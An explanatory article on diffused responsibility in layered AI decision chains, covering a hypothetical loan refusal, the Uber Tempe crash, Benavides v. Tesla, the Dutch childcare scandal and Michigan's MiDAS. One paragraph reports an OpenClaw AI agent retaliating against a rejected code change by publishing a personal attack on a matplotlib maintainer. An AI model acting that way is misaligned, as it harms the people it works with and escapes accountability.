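# How Layered AI Systems Diffuse Responsibility for a Harmful Decision

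## How a chain of components obscures who decided

Diffusion of responsibility in layered AI systems is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a harmful decision when several organisations, models and people contributed to it. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies now make many decisions this way. A supplier sells a score or an alert, the buyer feeds it into its own model or rule, and a member of staff approves the result. A *decision chain* is the sequence of data sources, models, rules and people that a decision passes through. An *upstream signal* is a score, alert, match or label that enters the chain early and feeds the later parts.

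A mistaken loan refusal can involve two automated systems and a human reviewer. A vendor (the *developer*, in AI regulation) computes a risk score from an applicant's payment history and wrongly marks her as likely to default. The lender (the *deployer*) uses its own model to combine that score with her income and the amount she wants to borrow, and the model recommends refusal. An underwriter, the employee who decides on loans, reads the recommendation and approves it. The applicant receives a refusal letter, although she would have repaid the loan in full.

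Suppose the applicant asks who turned her down. The vendor can truthfully say that it has never refused anybody a loan. It sells an estimate, it told the lender how often the estimate is wrong, and the lender chose how to use it. The lender's modelling team can say that their model worked as intended and that the vendor doesn't let customers inspect how it computes the score. The underwriter can say that nothing in the file contradicted the recommendation, and that a few minutes per file left no time to investigate further. The managers can say that they bought a reputable product and put a person at the end of the process.

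Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, describes the same arrangement in hiring as "a chain in which every participant can point one step away". Montgomery adds that an institution can say the system decided or that a person did, depending on which suits it at the time, and that either way the applicant can't challenge the decision.

The underwriter is a *nominal reviewer*, a person who formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. According to a 2023 post about automated lending on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), a computer can process only the kinds of data it has inputs for. If the applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital, the system may have no field for that, and the underwriter, the only person who could have listened to her explanation, is too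 busy working through a queue.

### What each party can know

Nobody in the example is lying, but each party knows only part of the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along an AI supply chain, the network of firms that supply the data, models and services behind an AI product. The firm that builds a model knows its limits and how it usually fails, but does not know how customers will use it. The firms that adapt the model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less skilled. The organisation that uses it understands its own business best, but may never hear of weaknesses that firms earlier in the chain have already found.

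Commercial secrecy accounts for some of this. In other cases, a supplier does not realise it has created a risk, or the risk exists only when components are combined. For example, a short credit history might lower an applicant's credit score, while the lender's model separately penalises short histories. Each component would pass its own tests, but the combined system would count the same fact twice.

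*Position is Power* (2025), a study of the hidden instructions that companies add to language models, uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an organisation can see of its own supply chain. In the setting it studies, each company can see only the instructions it wrote. People then tend to limit their responsibilities in the same way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes actors who take responsibility only for the component they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

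*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) represents a supply chain as a directed graph, with a node for each model or dataset and an arrow from each component to whatever depends on it. Whoever builds a component usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but can't see interactions between components beyond some number of steps, *m*. Components may also become inseparable. The paper compares many AI products to a blended soup rather than a Lego model that a customer can take apart. If the lender had trained its model on years of the vendor's scores, no one could later isolate the vendor's contribution and examine it.

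### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

The problem is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means, and instead asked whether each individual's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted freely.

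Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), she found many hands at several levels at once: companies where no one makes all the development decisions, teams that write separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and the hardware underneath. She described three other barriers to accountability. Developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies keep ownership while disclaiming liability in their licence terms.

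Cooper, Nissenbaum and their colleagues think machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible. If a developer promises that a skin-cancer detector will be 94% accurate, it can say that any misdiagnosis was one of the expected errors. The vendor of the credit score can make the same excuse.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the consequences as long as it works to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of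 money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame, such as knowledge and control.

Matthias considered having a human expert check every output but set this remedy aside. The example was a cancer-diagnosis program meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. The lender in the loan case does have a human reviewer, but the reviewer does little of the checking that the remedy requires.

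The loan only partly fits this account. A lender can freeze its model between updates and compare the vendor's scores with the repayment records of people it lent to. It cannot easily find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them as a test, so wrongful refusals leave little evidence. This obstacle is serious but ordinary. Much of the apparent gap here comes from knowledge that nobody gathered or passed on.

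People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room measured this water directly, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident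 began, and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the explanation stopped there. An underwriter is in a similar position, because the screen displays a recommendation and the log records a human decision. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence, makes the underwriter even less likely to raise a real objection.

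### Whether the gaps can be closed

A common reply is that people built these arrangements and can rebuild them. Cooper and colleagues say the barriers are not necessarily essential to software. They attribute them to how companies produce software and institutions adopt it, the mystique around computers, and the economics of the industry. They call tracing a harm back through borrowed models "an addressable technical challenge". Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, make the same point about AI supply chains, which humans with agency set up and could design with failures in mind.

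*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) goes further and proposes remedies. The first is to describe the harm more narrowly. No single person caused the whole of a giant oil spill, but particular people skipped particular safety precautions. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks, because some failures are so common in organisations that any competent manager should expect them. Thompson admits that the harm may still exceed the sum of individual blame, and therefore also proposes appointing named overseers to monitor how the organisation works and fix it, so that someone can be held to account next time. Thompson notes the irony that this response to the problem of many hands creates more hands.

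For the lender, that could mean naming one manager who must test the vendor's score every quarter, lend to a sample of rejected applicants to find out how many repay, and answer for it if the tests are not done. The vendor's secrecy would then be a much weaker excuse. Philosophers have also questioned how fundamental the problem is. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that writers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short "in principle" when people act together.

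From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements there is nobody who could answer for the harm, however hard people try. Their test case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). After its proposed code change was rejected, one OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it.

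Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Thompson less than it seems. They say that effort fails *while the arrangement persists*, but they allow that changing the arrangement, as Thompson proposed, may make accountability possible. Their evidence is also thin on the theme that matters most for the loan. Formal responsibility without real authority, the theme closest to the underwriter's position, rests on six coded passages. The lender can also be identified and located, unlike the operator of the OpenClaw agent.

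### Four questions that people run together

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. For a wrongly refused loan, it can mean what caused the harm, who is to blame, who must pay, or who must explain, and the answers can all be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* traces many of the distinctions to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated causal responsibility from liability and from the duties of a role.

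What caused the harm is a question of fact, and it can have several correct answers at once. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, define blame as causation plus fault. A vendor that tested its score carefully and still got this applicant wrong helped cause the refusal without being at fault, while a lender that noticed a run of odd refusals and carried on is at fault.

*Who must pay* is partly a policy choice. A legislature may charge a party that did nothing wrong, either because that party has the money or because it is best placed to prevent the next case. Money is only one remedy. The applicant may care more about getting the loan, and later applicants may care more about somebody correcting the score.

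*Who must explain* depends on relationships. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition both Cooper and Nguyen use, says accountability exists when an actor has to justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences. The applicant dealt with the lender, so the lender is the natural party to explain, even if the vendor made the mistake. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, also counts the job of revising a bad decision as part of accountability, and someone can take on that job without having been to blame for the decision.

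Hopkins, Cen and colleagues worked out how a long chain makes a decision harder to explain. They consider a common kind of explanation, which estimates how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The lender can make this estimate for its own model, but it has to rely on the vendor to estimate how the applicant's history affects the score. It then multiplies the two estimates, following the chain rule of calculus. Each estimate contains some error, and multiplying them compounds it.

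For a straight chain of *d* components, they prove that the expected squared error at the end is at most

*C*<sup>*d*−1</sup> × (the error at the start) + (a term that accumulates along the way).

The constant *C* depends on how strongly each component reacts to its inputs and how noisy the estimates are. If *C* is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. As chains grew longer and wider, the pieced-together explanation diverged further from the one an analyst with access to the whole system would get. People who followed it would have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision. An applicant could therefore receive an honest explanation and still spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Because the networks were so simple, the simulations don't show how large the effect would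 be at a real lender.

### A worked example

Some numbers help with the question of cause. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the vendor's score wrongly marks 50 good applicants as risky. The lender's model follows the score in 95% of those cases, so on average it recommends refusing 47.5 of them. The underwriter overturns 4% of refusals. That leaves

50 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 45.6,

or about 46 good applicants without a loan. The sum assumes that the underwriter overturns mistaken refusals no more often than sound ones, which is roughly what to expect from someone with little to go on besides the score.

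A *but-for cause* is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Here the score, the model and the underwriter all qualify. The 46 would have their loans if the score had been right, if the model had disregarded it in these cases, or if the underwriter had caught the mistakes. Because the numbers multiply, about 23 wrongful refusals would remain if the vendor halved its errors, if the model followed the bad scores half as often, or if the underwriter let through half as many of the refusals.

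So each layer is a cause of all 46 refusals. Each layer's share is 100%, which makes the total 300%, so the people responsible for one layer are wrong to say they were only a third of the problem. Real accidents can have this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and any one of them might not have been fatal without the others.

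Suppose the lender also has an old rule against lending to anyone who has moved house three times in two years. The rule uses neither the score nor the model, but it happens to apply to the same 47.5 people. The underwriter still reviews every refusal and overturns 4%.

| What someone corrects | Wrongful refusals, original chain | Wrongful refusals, with the rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 | 45.6 |
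| The score only | 0 | 45.6 |
| The model only | 0 | 45.6 |
| The rule only | no rule | 45.6 |
| The model and the rule | no rule | 0 |
| The underwriter's review | 0 | 0 |

With the rule in place, correcting only the model or only the rule changes nothing, because the other still leads to the same refusals. Neither is a but-for cause any longer, though each was enough to produce the refusals, a situation called *overdetermination*. The team behind the model and the author of the rule can both truthfully say that fixing their own part would not have helped any applicant.

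The vendor is not a but-for cause either, because the rule did not rely on the vendor's score. If it had, correcting the score would have kept both the rule and the model from producing the harmful decision, and the vendor would be a but-for cause. An outsider cannot tell these situations apart without knowing what data the rule uses.

Only the underwriter's review, which comes after both the model and the rule, still passes the but-for test. Applying the test strictly would therefore single out the person with perhaps the least information and the least power. The test alone would make the underwriter a moral crumple zone, even without press coverage. Lawyers have long known about this weakness. In their standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and American courts generally treat both fires as causes. Researchers have also proposed numerical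 measures of causal responsibility that give partial weight to overdetermined causes.

Once a court has settled causation, it must decide who pays. Under *negligence*, a party pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen. This rule works for a lender that ignored warning signs, but Reed and colleagues doubt that foresight will remain a workable basis for responsibility as AI systems become more autonomous. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, often without any proof that it was careless. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the revised EU Product Liability Directive extends this strict liability to makers of defective components and software. But product liability laws mostly cover injury and property damage, so a borrower who was refused a loan may get nothing.

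*Shared liability* lets a court hold several parties liable for the same harm, either by making each pay a share of the damages or by letting the victim collect the full amount from one of them, who must then recover the rest from the others. Reed and colleagues favour a similar approach for regulators, in which the organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible and its suppliers would answer according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Where the applicant can collect everything from one defendant, the applicant can leave the vendor and the lender to work out how much each was responsible for the refusal.

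## The fatal Uber test drive in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The decision chain resembled the lender's. Sensors and software labelled the objects around the car, more software turned the labels into a driving plan, and a paid *safety driver* sat behind the wheel to step in when the plan was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

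Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route that Uber's test cars had covered some 50,000 times. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

### The last six seconds

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used the label to assign a likely goal. It then combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict a path. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

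Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her past positions and started again. It therefore lost the record of her steady movement across the lanes, which was the best evidence that she was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
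| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
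| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. For that second, the software held off braking while it checked whether the hazard was real. It then braked hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

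The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, travelling at 19.3 m/s, when the delay began. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have hit her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 18 mph instead of 39. But the limit on how fast braking could build up would have kept the impact speed near 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. After the crash Uber removed the delay and quadrupled that limit, which on the same estimate would have brought the impact speed down to about 24 mph.

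### Why each layer relied on another

Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, which in practice left this hazard to the safety driver. The company knew that people crossed this way. Its training course sent motorised dummies into the path of trainee safety drivers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

Uber also relied on the safety driver in emergencies. It had the software delay braking because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The safety driver, Vasquez, was supposed to spot real hazards. But the software gave no warning when the delay began, and when the alarm sounded, Vasquez had a fifth of a second left before the crash.

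The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. That left Uber's software and the safety driver to detect hazards and brake, though the software braked less readily than Volvo's system.

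Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also staged the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it fixed the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

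Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and dropped the second person, which let the company run more cars. The remaining driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching.

A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Each car carried only one person, so there was seldom a witness to report one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

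Vasquez, in turn, relied on the software. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at catching failures when they are rare. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log has no record of this.

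State and federal authorities relied on Uber to keep its testing safe. Arizona required only that someone be able to direct the vehicle if necessary, and did not require Uber to apply for permission to test. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit voluntary safety assessments but did not evaluate the ones it received.

### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the end of March 2018, on undisclosed terms. A year later the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in the local prosecutor's office, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

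The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

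Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job as well. The company's policy called for a drug test after a crash, but no one tested Vasquez. (A police specialist examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for a test, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.)

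Several of these failures were but-for causes. The car would probably have avoided Herzberg, or at least hit her more slowly, if the driver had been attentive or if Volvo's own automatic braking had been on. In a simulation by Uber, the software it was using six months later recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped the car in time. The NTSB's ordering of "probable" and "contributing" causes therefore doesn't rank them by how necessary each was to the outcome. It isn't a legal verdict either, since the board does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

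### The driver as a moral crumple zone

The criminal outcome fits what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Only Vasquez was convicted, although Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Uber's design depended on one person staying alert for hours while almost nothing went wrong, which people are known to be bad at. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

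The term fits less well when it comes to control, because Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car was about 243 feet from Herzberg when it came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached her.

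That makes Vasquez very different from the underwriter in the loan example, who had little time or information. Matthias's conditions for blame were knowledge and control, and Vasquez had both. She knew that Uber banned phone use, and her training had covered jaywalkers and the software's limitations. Watching the road was the main part of her job. If drifting attention were a full excuse, nobody employed to watch a dangerous machine could be at fault for not watching it.

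The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as deliberate and also as a typical effect of automation complacency. If most people in that seat would eventually look away, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. That reasoning would apply to a few seconds of drifting attention after 73 uneventful laps, but a television programme that plays for the whole trip is harder to call a lapse. Vasquez deserved some blame, and Uber's managers had good reason to expect that someone would do what she did, because they had already caught 18 drivers using their phones.

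Elish objected that the explanation of Three Mile Island stopped at the operators, who had in fact made mistakes. In Tempe, the safety investigators looked well beyond the operator, but the criminal case did not. Part of the reason may be the problem of many hands. A prosecutor could show a jury video of Vasquez looking down. To make a case against Uber, the prosecutor would have had to find criminal fault in separate decisions made by the engineers who limited the braking, the managers who removed the second person and the supervisors who did not watch the footage.

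### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the fault, which the Arizona prosecutors could not do. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to the news site Electrek, the car was going about 62 mph when it passed a flashing red light and a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case for law students, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people standing near it.

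McGee was a customer, not an employee, so Tesla was not liable for his carelessness as an employer would be. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon had to show that the product was defective. They said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the automatic brakes respond to obstacles outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

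Tesla's main answer was that a human's carelessness had broken the chain of causation. The law requires a but-for cause that is also a *proximate cause*, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is a but-for cause of a later stabbing, but the attacker's choice normally relieves the shop of responsibility.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and his hands were on the wheel for the final 20 seconds, so he was driving the car himself. He admitted he would have stopped if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and a product isn't a legal cause of an accident merely because it gave someone the opportunity to be careless.

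The usual reply is that the driver's inattention was foreseeable. If a design is defective because it lets drivers stop paying attention, the maker should have guarded against that danger, and their inattention can hardly count as an unforeseeable interruption. Tesla had notice of the danger. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The reply is less convincing about McGee's foot on the accelerator. A camera might have made him look up, though nobody can be sure, and by pressing the accelerator he was doing more than trusting the car.

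Judge Beth Bloom left that question to the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) reports that her 70-page pretrial opinion largely rejected the argument that only the driver was to blame. It also notes that this case was harder for Tesla than the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which Tesla won, because the driver in that crash had been drinking and was among those suing, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders.

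Under *comparative fault*, a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame, and the court adjusts the damages to match. The percentages must add up to 100, unlike the causal shares in the loan example. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to a post by Marquette University Law School (2025). McGee had settled separately and was not a party to the trial. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share from Tesla.

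The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the award to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, and Tesla's motion gives $70 million for Angulo.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensation in total | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
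| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the court did not reduce them by McGee's share of the fault. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, and only the rest depends on the jury's percentages. Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla adds $1.29 million to what it owes.

Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, measured after the reduction for fault. The cap would then be 3 × $42.57 million, or about $128 million, and the total would fall to about $170 million. Each percentage point of fault would change the total by $5.16 million, because it would affect both the compensation and the cap. If the court instead based the cap on the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive damages.

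Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the missing features were not standard in 2019, and that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety technology without adding others. It also warns that brakes that react to objects outside the lane may respond to threats that don't exist and cause a rear-end collision. Uber gave a similar reason for its one-second delay. The risk is real, but it doesn't justify omitting a camera that checks whether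 the driver is watching, or failing to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

If the appeals court accepts that McGee was the sole cause, Tesla's share of the fault will fall from 33% to zero, and the company will no longer owe punitive damages.

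## False fraud accusations in Dutch and Michigan benefits

The *Benavides* jury could assign part of the fault to a driver who had already settled. When a government computer wrongly labels someone a fraudster, that person has a harder time holding anyone responsible, because the law may shield the state, its officials or both. Benefit systems in the Netherlands and Michigan each produced tens of thousands of wrongful decisions, and inquiries and courts then spent years determining who should be held responsible.

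### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settled the correct amount after the year ended. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves.

From 2013 the administration used a *risk classification model* to score applications every month. The self-learning model adjusted its weights using past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect. The highest-scoring files went to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this official received no explanation of the score. The official knew that a computer had ranked the file as suspicious, but not whether the reason was an odd number of childcare hours or a low income. Parents had to send in contracts, invoices and bank statements, often without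 learning what they had supposedly done wrong.

The Dutch data protection authority found that from March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's risk indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreigners living lawfully in the country could also claim the benefit, so citizenship alone did not determine whether an application was valid.

A self-learning model can also reinforce a bias of this kind. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each make errors in 10% of their files, and officials check 300 files from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find about 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the model counts every unchecked file as correct, it will rate the first group as three times as risky, and officials will check even more of that group's files.

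The repayment demands that followed ruined families. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full contribution had to repay the benefit for the entire year. If she had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share, she owed the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have cost her a few hundred euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

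The model could be a but-for cause of a particular family's harm, because officials might not have opened the file without the high score. Whether the model caused the scandal as a whole is less clear. Anti-fraud teams also investigated entire childminding agencies based on other signals and stopped payments to the agencies' clients. If officials could check only a fixed number of files, a fairer model would have changed which families they checked, but the repayment rule would still have turned those families' small errors into large debts.

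The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data. It fined the administration another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, and both fines went from one part of the state to another.

A parliamentary committee had already reported in *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax administration, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The same month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again found failures in all three branches of government.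 The official response illustrates the problem of many hands, because the blame was accurate but widely spread, and few individuals suffered lasting consequences.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Nearly 70,000 applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000. Parents who lost more must go through a further assessment, and the government plans to finish these assessments in 2027.

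### How a mismatch in Michigan became fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. According to Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in the federal appeals case *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), an investigation usually began when a former employer disputed a claim or when MiDAS compared benefit payments with wage records.

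Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. To compare the two, MiDAS divided each quarter's wages by 13, which was a serious flaw. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS treats her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, so she appears to have concealed income in January, when she had no work.

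MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud" or explain what had raised suspicion. The first question asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer if it was no. The second asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and the answer she chose from a list decided the case.

| Claimant's answer | Result |
|---|---|
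| Needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else reported or filed for her | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid when she reported | Overpayment by mistake |
| Reported net pay, or misunderstood the reporting rules | Overpayment by mistake |
| Thought her employer had reported her earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Case leaves the automated process |
| No answer by the deadline | Fraud |

People had about ten days to answer the questionnaires. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automated fraud findings resulted from a missing reply.

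Claimants found to have committed fraud generally had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times their value. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, had received $7,095, and the agency demanded $35,475. Interest ran at 1% a month, compounded daily, which turns a debt of $5,000 into about $8,080 in four years. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but state auditors found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number on its letters.

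None of this required sophisticated software. In a December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It used *logic trees*, fixed rules that led from each answer to a result.

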